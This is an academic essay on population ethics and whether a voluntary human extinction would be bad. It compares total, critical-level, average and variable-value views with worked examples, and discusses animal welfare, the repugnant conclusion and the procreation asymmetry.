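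The last people born also can't have agreed to the decision to stop having children, yet they will grow old with no younger workers. They have a serious complaint if their elders made no provision for this. But if the only remedy were to force other women to bear children who would become their carers, those women could object at least as strongly. The last-born therefore seem to be owed machines, stores of medicine and well-built houses, but not a younger generation.

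### Lenman on the timing of the end

Under Finneron-Burns's restriction, people can care about extinction without having been wronged by it, and James Lenman offers an account of why they would. In *On becoming extinct* (2002), he argues that, from an impersonal point of view, it doesn't matter when humanity ends. As Scheffler summarises the argument in a note, it starts from the fact that human beings will become extinct some day in any case. Lenman sees no grand story or higher purpose that a longer history would fulfil. The last generation will have nobody to follow it whether it lives in the year 3000 or the year 300,000.

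The certainty of an end isn't enough to support this conclusion. Lenman must also claim that additional generations don't make history as a whole better, which Parfit would deny.

But Lenman does think people have good reasons to want the end to come later. He calls them generation-centred reasons, because each belongs to a particular generation. People want successors who will remember them and take an interest in their work, and ordinary parents want to leave behind something they value. Lenman thinks wanting this can be a central and virtuous part of an ethical life.

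A generation's reasons to want successors resemble a father's reason to care about his own daughter. Every father of a daughter has such a reason, but it would be odd to conclude that there should be as many daughters as possible. Similarly, each generation can have reason to want successors even though there is no date before which humanity's end would be impersonally bad. If a generation in the year 3000 chose to have no successors, our own reasons would give us little basis for objecting, because we would already have had successors for about a thousand years.

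Generation-centred reasons can also be outweighed. Lenman holds that wanting successors becomes pathological when people have children no matter how badly they expect those children's lives to go. It is wrong to create many people who we know will suffer, though the ordinary risks of human life needn't deter anyone from having children. So if a last generation could expect its children to live in misery, its wish to be remembered would be a poor reason for having them.

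### A contented last generation

Vinding's childless world has robot carers and no regret, so it avoids most of these troubles. Suppose people there have also known since childhood that they would be the last, and fill their lives with friendship, music and short projects. Then neither the material burdens nor Finneron-Burns's two remaining reasons give anyone grounds for complaint. Lenman's reasons are also much weaker, because they depend on a wish for successors that these people don't have. At most, one might think they lack an admirable kind of concern for what comes after them.

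It matters how these people became content. Scheffler imagines that a powerful being offers people in the infertile world a drug that makes them falsely believe there will be later generations. They would feel better, but he thinks most of us would prefer the being to restore the generations themselves. If people are calm only because they have taken such a drug, or because a government has hidden what they are giving up, they may have lost something without noticing. But if they know all the facts and are still content, it is hard to say what they are missing. Anyone who insists that their lives are emptier than ours would have to explain why a friendship is worth having only if there will be people in the year 2500.

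Some people would also probably not be content. Suppose one couple in this world longs for grandchildren. They are free to have a child, but that child would grow up without companions of its own age and would probably die alone. When almost everyone else stops having children, the few who want to continue lose any realistic chance of doing so. Their complaint is real, but it faces the same difficulty as the complaint of the last-born, because resolving it would require other people to have children they don't want.

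*Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* argues that whoever causes human extinction wrongs our forebears, who gave up their lives, limbs and livelihoods for posterity, by making their sacrifices less worthwhile. The last generation's contentment does not answer this complaint, because the complaint belongs to the forebears. If the dead can be wronged at all, though, the complaint is stronger against a sudden end next year than against a slow one. A soldier who died in 1944 so that his country's children could grow up free did not die for nothing if they and thirty more generations grew up free.

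## Valuing the human and animal lives that survival would add or remove

If the last generation is content and has wronged nobody, one remaining reason to regret the end of the species is that future lives never begin. How much this matters depends on how one adds lives together and whether one also counts the animals that humans breed or crowd out. People who add lives together usually assume that an extra happy life can make an outcome better. Defenders of the procreation asymmetry deny this, though they agree that an extra miserable life makes an outcome worse.

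### Four ways of adding lives together

Let N be the number of individuals who ever live in an outcome, and T the sum of their lifetime welfare. Hilary Greaves, in *Population axiology*, discusses four ways of valuing the outcome that need little more than these two numbers:

- total view: T
- critical-level view: T − cN, where c is the critical level
- average view: T / N
- variable value view: g(N) × T / N, where the weight g(N) rises with population size but gradually flattens out

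On the total view, an extra life changes the value of an outcome by its own welfare. On the critical-level view, it changes the value by its welfare minus a critical level, c, so adding a life worth living can make the outcome worse if its welfare is below c. On the average view, an extra life improves the outcome only if its welfare is above the average of the others. The variable value view is close to the total view when few individuals have lived and close to the average view when a great many have.

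Suppose 100 people have lived at welfare 6. If the species survives, another 50 people will live at welfare 4, and nothing changes for the first 100. Let the critical level be 5 and the weight be 200N/(N + 100), which approaches 200 as N grows but never reaches it.

Survival raises the total from 600 to 800, so it is better by 200 on the total view. On the critical-level view, each new person counts as 4 − 5 = −1, so survival is worse by 50. Survival is also worse on the average view, because the average falls from 6 to 800/150, or 5.33. The variable value view multiplies the average by a weight, which survival raises from 100 to 120. The value rises from 100 × 6 = 600 to 120 × 5.33 = 640, so survival is better on this view.

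The 50 new people have lives well worth living, and their existence does not make the first 100 worse off. Greaves asks how adding such people could make things worse, and it is hard to see how an averagist could answer. Defenders of a critical level have a better answer. Mogensen notes that some of them want to give weight to long, unified lives. On the total view, one long life at welfare 10 is as good as two short lives at 5 each, but with a critical level of 5 the long life is better, by 5 to 0.

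### Adding wild animals to the example

Now suppose that if humans die out, 1,000 wild animals will live at welfare 0.5 in the space they leave, and that none of these animals will live if humans survive.

| View | Humans die out, no animals | Humans survive | Humans die out, 1,000 animals live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 600 | 800 | 1,100 |
| Critical level of 5 | 100 | 50 | −4,400 |
| Average | 6 | 5.33 | 1 |
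| Variable value | 600 | 640 | 183 |

The total view now favours extinction. Each animal's life adds very little, but together these lives add 500, while the 50 later people would add only 200.

The critical-level and average views switch to favouring survival. Each animal is 4.5 below the critical level, so together the animals count as −4,500, which far outweighs the 50 points lost through survival. The average also drops to 1 because the animals greatly outnumber the people. The variable value view already favoured survival and now does so much more strongly, since 1,100 individuals have a weight of about 183 but an average of only 1.

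Something like this trade-off may exist in reality. Mogensen cites estimates that land vertebrate species have declined by an average of 28% over about forty years and marine vertebrates by 22%. If those animals' lives are worth living, human survival probably means losing a great many small goods. But the brightening Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable for animals in roughly a billion years, and perhaps only our descendants' technology could prevent this. If so, our survival may mean more wild animals in the long run.

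If a positive critical level applies to animals, emptying the forests and seas would be an improvement, and saving the biosphere from the Sun would be a mistake. Mogensen finds this astonishing, and it is a serious objection to the critical-level view, which philosophers adopted partly to avoid an unwelcome conclusion of the total view.

### The repugnant conclusion

Parfit named this the repugnant conclusion: for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, other things equal, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. The ten billion figure comes from his original wording, which *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh, Tännsjö and 26 co-authors, 2021) quotes. On the total view, the conclusion follows from arithmetic. Ten billion people at welfare 100 have a total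 welfare of one trillion. Ten trillion people at 0.1 have the same total, so adding one more person at that level makes the larger population better.

Parfit later imagined the larger population as animals with only slight pleasures, like cows munching grass or lizards basking in the sun. The example with 1,000 animals is much the same, but smaller.

The other three views avoid the repugnant conclusion. On the variable value view above, no number of lives at 0.5 can be worth more than 200 × 0.5 = 100, far less than the 600 of the first 100 people. But all three imply the sadistic conclusion, that it can be better to add people with terrible lives than people with good ones. Suppose we could add to the first 100 people either one person in torment, at −5, or the 50 people at 4. The tormented person lowers the average only to 5.89, while the 50 lower it to 5.33, so on the average view we should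 add the tormented person. With a critical level of 5, the result is the same, because the tormented person counts as −10 and the 50 as −50. The variable value view gets this case right, but on it adding the tormented person (592) is better than adding the 1,000 mildly contented animals (183). *Revisiting variable-value population principles* proves that, given a fairly mild assumption about what happens as populations grow, every view in a large class that avoids the repugnant conclusion implies the sadistic one.

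Greaves describes a further dilemma for critical-level views. They still imply that an enormous population with lives just above the critical level is better than a smaller one, however good the lives in the smaller one are. This is nearly the repugnant conclusion if the level is low, but a high level implies that adding people with quite good lives makes the world worse. Some philosophers replace the single level with a range, as *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* explains. If the range ran from 3 to 5, we could not rank the outcome of adding the 50 people at 4 against the original.

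The variable value view may also be closer to the total view than it seems. In *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, Spears and Stefánsson (2024) require two leading versions to satisfy only a very weak form of the principle that adding good lives does not make things worse. Given plausible assumptions about how many people live across all of history and how well, both versions are then almost totalist. For the weak principle to hold, the weight can hardly have begun to flatten at a population as large as ours. They conclude that anyone who rejected the total view only because of the repugnant conclusion should dislike these views too.

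### What the impossibility theorems show

Parfit hoped to find a better theory, which he called "Theory X", with none of these faults. Gustaf Arrhenius and others have since proved that no theory can have everything he wanted. Their impossibility theorems show that no ranking of populations can satisfy all of a short list of conditions, even though each condition seems obviously right.

One condition in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011) is that a population is better than another of the same size if its members all have equal welfare and are better off than anyone in the other. Another condition rules out an extreme form of the sadistic conclusion. A further condition requires slightly more than avoiding the "very repugnant conclusion", on which enough barely good lives can make up for terrible lives as well as for the loss of excellent ones. The total view implies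 this conclusion. For example, it ranks a population of 100 people at welfare −6 and 2,500 at 0.5, a total of 650, above 100 people at 6, a total of 600.

The theorems show that at least one of their conditions is false, however obvious it seems, but not which one. A view about populations that violates one of the conditions may therefore still be true. Greaves points out that every theorem so far includes a condition that rules out the repugnant conclusion or a close relative of it, and that the total view violates none of the others. So anyone who can accept the repugnant conclusion and its relatives can reject that condition in each theorem and keep the rest. Refusing to rank outcomes as better or worse doesn't help much, because Arrhenius has proved parallel results about what people ought to choose.

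Zuber and colleagues argue that a theory need not avoid the repugnant conclusion to be acceptable. Spears (2021), in *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary*, reports that the 29 signatories hold this position for different reasons. Some think the conclusion is true, others are unsure but think it would matter little, and others think it makes no sense. One commenter on Spears's post objected that a list of distinguished names is not an argument. That seems fair, but Spears and Budolfson do give an argument in *Repugnant conclusions*. They contend that the usual definitions are too narrow, and that on a better one every candidate theory implies some repugnant conclusion. If so, implying one is not a special problem for the total view.

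The Swedish philosopher Simon Knutsson doesn't find population ethics so difficult. He thinks people disagree about whether a theory is satisfactory mainly because they start from different judgments, for example about whether happiness can counterbalance the suffering of others. Someone who thinks it never can will reject any condition that assumes it sometimes does. Negative utilitarianism, the simplest theory on which it never can, ranks outcomes with less suffering as better. People often object that this makes human extinction desirable, but Mogensen replies that other animals would go on suffering without us. The theory does clearly imply that the end of every being that can suffer is desirable, which is no easier to believe than that human extinction is.

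### Priority for the worse off, and equality

None of the four formulas gives extra weight to those who are badly off. Prioritarians think a gain in welfare matters more the worse off its recipient is, so they convert each life's welfare with a curve that rises more and more slowly, then add up the results. With the curve f(w) = 10(1 − e^(−w/10)), for example, a life at 6 counts as 4.5 and a life at −6 counts as −8.2, so misery weighs more than an equal amount of happiness. If the future contains many bad lives, a prioritarian should be more pessimistic about it than a total utilitarian.

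The prioritarian curve also reduces the value of the best lives more than that of modest ones. A life at 0.5 counts as 0.49, so about nine of the wild animals equal one person at 6, compared with twelve on the total view. In the example, extinction with the animals scores 939 and human survival scores 616. Prioritarianism therefore makes the repugnant conclusion easier to reach, although many people would expect a theory that favours the worse off to have kinder implications.

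Egalitarians object to inequality itself. Mogensen examines an argument that this should lead them to favour extinction, because as long as people go on having children, some people will be worse off than others through no fault of their own. Inequality can be measured by adding up the differences between every pair of individuals. The first 100 people are all at 6, so there is no inequality among them. Adding the 50 later people creates 5,000 pairs with a difference of 2, so total inequality rises from 0 to 10,000.

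This result depends on how inequality is measured. Arrhenius compares two people at welfare levels 10 and 20 with a population in which one person is at 10 and 999 are at 20. The smaller population has one unequal pair. The larger has 999, but it also has 498,501 equal pairs. If equal relationships are good and unequal ones bad, the larger population may be better even on an egalitarian view. Mogensen thinks the assumptions behind the argument for extinction are credible if inequality matters in itself at all. But egalitarians usually care about welfare too, so they could accept that extinction is better for equality and still think it much worse overall.

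### May's case from animal suffering

In *Would Human Extinction Be a Tragedy?*, the American philosopher Todd May (2018) suggests that human extinction might be both a tragedy and a good thing. He compares humanity to tragic characters like Lear, who do serious wrong but keep our sympathy as they fall. Humanity does wrong by heating the climate, taking over ecosystems and raising vast numbers of animals in misery, and May sees no sign that it will stop. Yet without humans the world would lose art, science and a kind of wonder that few if any other animals can feel.

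May asks how many innocent people we should be willing to sacrifice to save the works of Shakespeare, and thinks even one would be too many. He also imagines a bomb in the Louvre, where first responders can save either several visitors or the art, and doubts that many of us would seriously consider saving the art. If our culture isn't worth a few human lives, he argues, it can't be worth the torment of so many animals, unless animals matter far less than we do.

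The Shakespeare case is weaker than it looks, because refusing to kill for *Hamlet* doesn't show that *Hamlet* adds little to the world. Refusing to take a stranger's kidney by force likewise doesn't show that the life it would save is worth little. The Louvre case avoids this problem, since the responders are only choosing what to save. But both cases leave out most of what survival would bring, because they include art and science as benefits of human survival but omit billions of people enjoying their lives.

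May's later book, *Should We Go Extinct?* (2024), corrects this. His summary of it, *5 Vital, Moral Questions About Perpetuating the Human Race*, begins with happiness, which he says outweighs unhappiness over a lifetime for most of us. He then weighs this against the animals killed for food. Americans slaughter about eight billion chickens, 130 million pigs and 32 million cows a year. He estimates that a typical American eats 1,560 chickens, nearly 22 pigs and 65 cows in a lifetime. The figure for cows must be wrong, though the chickens matter much more to the argument. Slaughtering 32 million cows a year comes to only about a tenth of a cow per American, or six or seven in 65 years of eating meat.

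At about six weeks each, 1,560 chickens live for a total of 180 years, more than twice as long as the person who eats them. If that person's life is worth 100 units, the chickens' lives cancel out that value on the total view if they average −0.064 units each, so they need only be very slightly bad. A total utilitarian who thinks that factory-farmed chickens suffer at all seriously should find May's argument hard to dismiss.

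*Against Human Extinction* (Current Affairs, 2018) gives the obvious response that people could simply stop destroying the world. May largely agrees. His summary recommends having fewer factory farms, while helping people who rely on cheap meat, and slowing population growth through education and work for women. In a Lit Hub essay, he stresses that he claims only that it "might" be better for us to die out. Rosenthal (2024), in *Making Space for the Question in Should We Go Extinct?*, sums up the answer in May's book as a little of each.

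Fading would also be a slow way to help farm animals. At 1.4 children per woman, the population eventually halves about every fifty years, and the number of farm animals would fall at the same rate if diets stayed the same. A ban on the worst farms could do more within a decade. May's argument is therefore strongest if it applies only to a humanity that refuses to reform. He has no final answer to whether people now alive should also end their lives for the animals' sake, but he thinks their case is very different because, unlike people who never exist, they have much to lose.

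### Do wild animals have lives worth living?

May counts lost habitats against humanity. On the total view, that is correct only if the animals that would have lived there would have had lives worth living. If their lives would have been bad, paving over a field prevents some suffering, and our extinction would bring that suffering back.

The pessimistic case starts from the fact that many species produce enormous numbers of young and give them little or no care, and almost all the young die before they can breed. Suppose a frog lays 2,000 eggs and two of her young survive to adulthood. If the two survivors each have a lifetime welfare of 5 and the other 1,998 each have −0.01, the total is about −10. The survivors also routinely face hunger, cold, parasites and predators. Mogensen quotes the environmental philosopher J. Baird Callicott, who conjectured that animals on farms and in laboratories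 suffer no more than wild ones do.

But if the frog's lost young die before they can feel anything, the same sum is +10. Many early deaths are also quick, and a short life can contain more pleasure than pain. Mogensen considers the pessimistic arguments far from conclusive, and nobody has a reliable way to quantify the value of a tadpole's life.

May admits that nature is no paradise, but replies that no other species preys on others as widely as we do. This is true, but it only compares humans with other predators. To judge extinction, we need to know how much suffering there would be in a world without us, including suffering that no predator causes. Human extinction would close the farms and let wild populations grow. If farmed and wild animals both have bad lives, the result could be better or worse, depending on the numbers.

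The evidence about humans is slightly better, because people can be asked how happy they are. In surveys that Mogensen cites, 83.6% of people worldwide say they are very happy or quite happy, and about 32% say they are very happy. However, people may exaggerate their happiness, as Benatar argues.

### Farmed animals and the lexical reply

Most of the land vertebrates that people kill for food are chickens, and experts disagree about how good even their lives are. The critics Mogensen quotes describe birds so top-heavy that they spend most of the day lying down, often in their own waste, with blisters and sores. The agricultural economists F. Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk accept that the birds' lives are short and unexciting but deny that such farms cause large-scale suffering. They point out that the birds have plenty of food and water, and litter to scratch in, and that only about 5% die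 before slaughter. But low mortality is weak evidence of a good life when the birds live for only a few weeks.

Mogensen uses this dispute to introduce a reply to May that works even if chickens have bad lives. Suppose welfare has two parts, (a, b), where a measures higher goods such as understanding, autonomy and artistic creativity, and b measures lower goods such as simple pleasure. We add up each part separately across lives, then compare the totals by the higher part and use the lower part only to break ties. Philosophers call this a lexical ordering.

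Suppose one person's life has value (1, 0) and nine billion chickens' lives each have value (0, −1). Their total is (1, −9,000,000,000). This is better than (0, 0), the value of a world with neither, because 1 is greater than 0 and the second number matters only when the first numbers are equal. On this ordering, no number of slightly bad lives can outweigh one life with higher goods. The ordering also avoids the repugnant conclusion, since no number of lives with only simple pleasures can equal one life with higher goods. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, also defends a strong form of lexical superiority.

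In its simplest form, the reply implies that the tiniest amount of a higher good is worth more than any amount of ordinary pleasure. The existence of a person who enjoyed one line of a sonnet and nothing else would then justify the wretched lives of nine billion chickens, or nine trillion. The philosopher Jacob Nebel has proposed a version in which only a large enough difference in higher goods takes this priority. His version avoids the sonnet case but still needs a threshold somewhere.

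The lexical reply also depends on the chickens' lives being only slightly bad. May quotes an animal welfare group's account of pigs on factory farms, where workers often castrate male piglets without pain relief and some animals become too ill or injured to stand. If suffering like this also counts in the first part of the pair, the pigs' suffering can outweigh the value of human lives. The lexical reply can coherently justify valuing human survival despite a great deal of minor animal misery, but it is much less help to someone who thinks that what we do to pigs is terrible.

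### How the zero level and the choice of whom to count change the result

People who argue about extinction rarely say where the zero level is, but on the total view small changes to it can decide the issue. In the example with wild animals, extinction has a total of 1,100 and survival 800. Raising the zero level by a third of a point lowers everyone's welfare by that amount, and survival then has the higher total, because the reduction applies to 1,100 individuals under extinction and only 150 under survival. Two people could agree about what the animals feel and still reach opposite verdicts, because one of them thinks a life has to be slightly better to be worth living.

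Without the animals, the same change makes no difference, because the zero level would have to rise by more than four points before the 50 later people made the total worse. A critical level of 5 has the same effect on the ranking as raising the total view's zero level by 5, so a critical-level theorist and a total utilitarian may sometimes disagree only about what to call a life worth living. The average view doesn't need a zero level to rank these outcomes, since moving it changes every average by the same amount. On the variable value view, the better outcome in the first comparison changes from survival to extinction if the zero level rises by more than two points.

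How much to count animals' welfare is another choice that people often leave unstated. Many philosophers think that equal pains matter equally, whoever feels them, while others think that some beings have higher moral status. If an animal's welfare counts for less than 40% of a human's, the 1,000 animals add less than 200, and survival is again better on the total view. Leaving animals out is also a choice, since it gives their welfare a weight of zero.

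Critical-level theorists can also give each species its own level. The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson suggest a lower level for animals with less sense of their own past and future, and zero for animals that live only in the present. If the human level stays at 5 and the animals' level is 0, extinction is better than survival by 600 to 50. Survival is better only if the animals' level is above 0.55. But if ants have a level of zero, a large enough number of barely contented ants is better than any human civilisation. Mogensen therefore thinks that anyone who adopted a critical level to avoid the repugnant conclusion has good reason not to vary it by species.

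On the average view, the most important choice is which lives to count. Suppose 10,000 wild animals, also at welfare 0.5, had already lived and died. No decision can affect them, but if they count, the average without human survival or new animals is 0.554, and adding the 50 people at welfare 4 raises it to 0.571. Survival now raises the average, although it lowered it when only the first 100 people counted.

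Tarsney and Thomas prove in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that, when a large enough background population exists whatever we do, the average view gives nearly the same verdicts as a critical-level view whose critical level is that population's average welfare. The same holds for variable value views if the weight they give to population size has levelled off at the size of the background population. Spears and Stefánsson's work gives some reason to doubt that it has if we count only humans. Past animals vastly outnumber past humans, so whether we count them could affect these verdicts more than anything that happens to us.

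The results are even stranger if those animals had bad lives on average. If the 10,000 past animals are at −1 instead of 0.5, and the 50 later people are at −0.5, a level at which life is not worth living, adding those people still raises the average from −0.931 to −0.929. The average view therefore implies that it is better that they exist. The background population may also include animals on other planets. Mogensen cites an estimate of about 10²⁰ Earth-like planets in the observable universe, and if animals live on many of them, an averagist would have to guess how happy they are before saying whether humanity should continue.

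## Testing the claim that unborn people lose nothing

All four ways of adding lives together imply that a new life can make an outcome better if it is happy enough. Many people don't believe this. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". John Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, thinks that most people share this intuition, and he does too, but he concludes that it is mistaken. If Narveson is right, the happiness of people who would have lived in a longer future gives us no reason to regret a species' fading.

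Few people are neutral about creating miserable lives, however. Earl (2017), in *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry*, describes a child whose genetic condition would give her a very short life of little but intense pain. Creating her seems wrong if nothing important is at stake for anyone else, whereas a couple who decide against having a happy child seem to do nothing wrong. The procreation asymmetry makes a similar claim about outcomes, that adding a miserable life makes an outcome worse but adding a happy life doesn't make it better. It implies the principle of neutrality, which holds that adding lives worth living makes an outcome neither better nor worse.

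The philosopher Elliott Thornley instead states neutrality as a principle about duty, under which we may create people with good lives but don't have to. Like Boonin's principle about acts, this could excuse a species' choice to fade, but only the principle about outcomes could show that nothing is lost.

Broome points out how much we rely on that principle without noticing. When a safer road saves a young woman's life, she may have children and grandchildren, and in time her descendants' welfare far exceeds what she gained herself. Economists who put a value on road safety almost never count that welfare. The scarce resources new people use up don't justify leaving it out, because the woman uses up resources too, and nobody treats that as a reason to let her die.

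### A few miserable lives among billions

The Danish philosopher Nils Holtug imagines that the last few people on Earth can either repopulate it or have no children, and that they will be equally happy either way. Some of the people they could create would surely be miserable. Holtug suggests one in every 100,000, which means 100,000 miserable people in a population of ten billion. On the procreation asymmetry, their misery counts against creating this population, while the happiness of the other 9,999,900,000 seems to count for nothing. Holtug infers that the asymmetry favours extinction. He finds this so hard to believe that he treats it as a problem for the asymmetry rather than a reason to recommend extinction.

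*It's Good to Create Happy People*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same argument with a button that does nothing. Pressing the button and poking someone in the eye is worse than doing neither. If creating a happy person is as neutral as pressing the button, then creating billions of happy people and a few miserable ones is worse than creating nobody.

One can defend the asymmetry by accepting this result and explaining why it seems so strange. Knutsson, following the philosopher Christopher Meacham, argues that our dislike of extinction may have little to do with happy lives. We may care about the survival of the species, its languages and its knowledge, all of which end if the last people stay childless. To set these concerns aside, Meacham imagines a deity who can create either of two worlds, both full of well-off people who will have descendants indefinitely. One world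 also contains two extra people, one extremely happy and one whose life is just barely not worth living. Meacham's asymmetric theory implies that the deity should leave this pair out, and Meacham doesn't find that counterintuitive when extinction is not at stake.

Knutsson notes that one could change the case to include 100,000 extra happy people for each unhappy one. The deity's refusal then seems much less reasonable, even though no species or language is at stake. In another of his cases, humanity dies out after about ten generations whatever happens, but each generation has either 100 people or 200, all with good lives. Someone who thinks 2,000 happy people are clearly better than 1,000 has a reason, independent of extinction, to reject the asymmetry, though many people will probably have no strong opinion.

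### How neutral lives cancel harms

Mogensen (2021), in *Do not go gentle*, denies that the asymmetry favours extinction. Holtug has to assume that a bad change plus a neutral change must be bad overall, which the philosopher Johann Frick calls the decomposition principle. This principle is less safe than it sounds. Adding zero to a negative number leaves the sum unchanged, but adding a happy person can't be neutral in that sense.

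In the outcome (5, 6), Ada's lifetime welfare is 5 and Ben's is 6. In (5, absent), Ben never exists. If (5, absent) were exactly as good as both (5, 5) and (5, 6), those two would be exactly as good as each other. But (5, 6) is clearly better, because it is better for Ben and no worse for Ada. So if adding Ben is neutral at both levels, "neutral" must mean that the result is neither better than (5, absent), nor worse, nor exactly as good. Broome compares this with the choice Jean-Paul Sartre's student faced between looking after his mother and joining the Free French. Plausibly, neither option was better, yet they were not equally good.

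Now compare (5, absent), (5, 1) and (4, 4):

1. (4, 4) is better than (5, 1), because total welfare is 8 rather than 6 and Ada and Ben are equally well off.
2. (5, 1) is not worse than (5, absent), because it only adds Ben, whose life is worth living.
3. So (4, 4) is not worse than (5, absent). If it were, then (5, 1), which is worse than (4, 4), would be worse than (5, absent) as well.

Going from (5, absent) to (4, 4) involves one bad change, because Ada loses a point, and one neutral change, because Ben now exists. Yet the result isn't worse. Anyone who accepts neutrality therefore has a strong reason, independent of extinction, to reject the decomposition principle, and Holtug can't use the principle to show what the asymmetry implies.

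With a third person, Cleo, the argument can include a miserable life. In (5, −1, 5), Ben is miserable and Cleo is happy. This seems better than (5, 1, 1), because Cleo's gain of 4 outweighs Ben's loss of 2. By neutrality, (5, 1, 1) is not worse than Ada living alone, so (5, −1, 5) isn't worse either. The same reasoning applies to the proportions Holtug uses. Suppose one group has 100,000 new people, all at 1, and another has 99,999 at 5 and one at −1. In the second group, one person is 2 points worse off and everyone else is 4 points better off, so the second group seems better, and adding it is then no worse than adding nobody.

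This last step assumes that large gains for many people can outweigh misery for one. That is easy to accept when the unlucky person is at −1. If that person were at −1,000, some people would say that nobody should live in torment so that others can be delighted rather than content. They can still reject the decomposition principle because of the example with (4, 4), but doing so does not show that the happy lives of the future make up for its worst ones.

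### How neutral lives cancel benefits

Neutral lives can also cancel benefits. Suppose Ada would be better off if Ben existed, so the choice is between (5, absent) and (6, 1). Adding Ben looks like an improvement, since Ada gains a point and Ben has a life worth living. But (5, 5) is better than (6, 1), because its total is 10 rather than 7 and Ada and Ben are equally well off. By neutrality, (5, 5) is not better than (5, absent), so (6, 1) can't be better than (5, absent) either.

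The last members of a fading species would often gain from having successors, who could nurse them and finish their research. If happy lives are neutral, this gain may still not make survival better, because survival would also add billions of those lives, and they could cancel it. Frick, who accepts the asymmetry but values humanity for its own sake, faces the same difficulty. Mogensen claims only that neutral lives could conceivably cancel such values, because whether they do depends on the numbers.

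Under neutrality, survival may not be better even if the future lives are excellent. The outcome (6, 6), in which Ada and Ben each have welfare 6, looks far better than (5, absent), in which Ada has 5 and Ben never exists. But (5, 10) is arguably better than (6, 6), since Ben gains 4 and Ada loses only 1, and by neutrality (5, 10) is not better than (5, absent). If so, (6, 6) is not better than (5, absent) either. A defender of neutrality can therefore resist Holtug's claim that survival would be worse, but will find it hard to show that survival would be better.

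### Broome's conclusion

Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" and thinks it shows that the intuition must be rejected. His main example is climate change, which he expected in 2005 to kill hundreds of thousands of people a year and tens of millions in total. Warming will also change how many people ever live, partly because those who die young have no more children and partly because mass migration affects family size. If changes in numbers are neutral but can cancel harms, they will probably cancel even these deaths, and global warming will be neither good nor bad. Broome finds this absurd. Taxes and schools also affect how many children people have, so we would have to say the same about almost any large policy.

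Broome concludes that there is at most one level of welfare at which adding a person is neutral, as on the critical-level view. On this view, we can't ignore unborn people when judging a species' fading, because their numbers may matter more than everything else. Broome considers discounting later welfare to reduce their importance, but finds that incredible. At a rate of 1% a year, a death in Caesar's Gallic Wars would count about 400 million times as much as a death in the Second World War.

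He does think Narveson's idea might still hold as a claim about duty, which might apply to climate policy as well as to a couple's decision about having a child.

Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, replies that Broome uses "neutral" in two senses. If a neutral change leaves the value of the world unchanged, adding it to a bad change should give a bad result. But adding a happy person is neutral only in the sense that it makes the world neither better nor worse, and that definition allows it to cancel other changes.

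Rabinowicz also argues that Broome's theory has a similar problem. Suppose two people could live alone at 30 and 40, or live at 3 alongside 100 new people who are also at 3. With greedy neutrality, neither outcome is better, although the original two would lose almost everything. Broome has a single neutral level but thinks its location is vague. If it is 1, the larger population is better by 204 to 68, and if it is 3, the smaller one is better by 64 to 0. If both levels are acceptable, Broome can't say which outcome is better either. He could avoid this by making the range of acceptable levels very narrow, but he thinks that would create other problems.

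Broome also asks why adding a person should produce outcomes that we can't rank. Sartre's student had to weigh love against patriotism, but no such conflict arises when we add Ben. Rabinowicz answers with a theory of "better" in which one outcome is better than another if we are required to prefer it, and two outcomes are "on a par" if we may prefer either. Applied to fading, this would mean that one person may prefer a childless world and another a populated one, without either making a mistake. This seems to describe many people's views about having children more naturally than the claim that a new life starts to improve the world at an exact level of happiness.

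### Frick's replies

Frick initially answered Broome by giving up the decomposition principle. *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (Frick 2020) also explains why happy lives might not count in favour of creating people. Frick thinks that our reasons to make people's lives go well are conditional on their existence, and he compares procreation with promising. You have a reason to keep the promises you make and a reason not to make promises you can't keep. But you have no reason to make promises just so that there will be more kept promises.

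The comparison with promises makes the asymmetry look much less arbitrary. But a kept promise seems to have little value apart from the fact that someone made it, while a happy life contains many things the person living it is glad to have. Someone who thinks those things are worth bringing about will see the two cases as different. Aaron (2022) rejects such analogies and denies that Frick's conclusion follows from the idea that we should benefit people for their own sake. Nebel, in *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, reaches a view close to Frick's by treating happiness as a conditional good.

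In 2022 Frick changed his answer to Broome, and he now thinks that which of two outcomes is better can depend on what other options are available. If the only options are (5, absent) and (4, 4), then (5, absent) is better, so Ben's existence no longer cancels Ada's loss. If the only options are (5, absent) and (5, 1), then (5, 1) is not worse. But if all three are available, (5, 1) is worse than (5, absent), because choosing it would be unjust to Ben, who could have had 4. The three steps that led to greedy neutrality are therefore never all true for the same set of options.

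Mogensen objects that outcomes can arise without anyone choosing them. If a drought or a change in the climate determines which of her possible lives Ada has, nobody treats Ben unjustly, and the original three steps seem to work again. Frick says that (4, 4) is worse than (5, absent) because everyone in the first is worse off than everyone in the second, but that is true whether or not anybody chose the outcome. The objection matters for fading because a fall in the birth rate usually results from millions of private decisions, and nobody chooses the final population. Frick's revision may also weaken the reply to Holtug, which worked only because neutral lives could cancel harms.

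### Benatar's asymmetry between pain and pleasure

Benatar applies a similar idea within a single life. He claims that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives somebody. Suppose Ben would live through two periods, the first blissful and the second mildly painful, written (5, −1). If he never exists, he avoids the pain, which Benatar counts as an advantage. He also goes without the bliss, but Benatar doesn't count that as a disadvantage, because there is no Ben to be deprived of it. So never existing is better in one way and worse in none, and Benatar concludes that it is better overall. Since every real life contains some pain, his argument implies that everyone would have been better off never existing.

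One attraction of this view is that it would explain the procreation asymmetry. A couple have a reason not to create a miserable child because the absence of her pain is good, but no reason to create a happy one because the absence of her pleasure isn't bad.

Mogensen grants Benatar's claims about pain and pleasure for the sake of argument and tests the conclusion he draws from them. Another life, (1, 1), has mild pleasure in both periods and no pain. Benatar says that such a life is neither a harm nor a benefit, and that we should be indifferent between living it and never existing. But (5, −1) seems better than (1, 1), because the extra bliss in the first period outweighs the mild pain in the second. If never existing were better than (5, −1), it would also have to be better than (1, 1), which Benatar denies.

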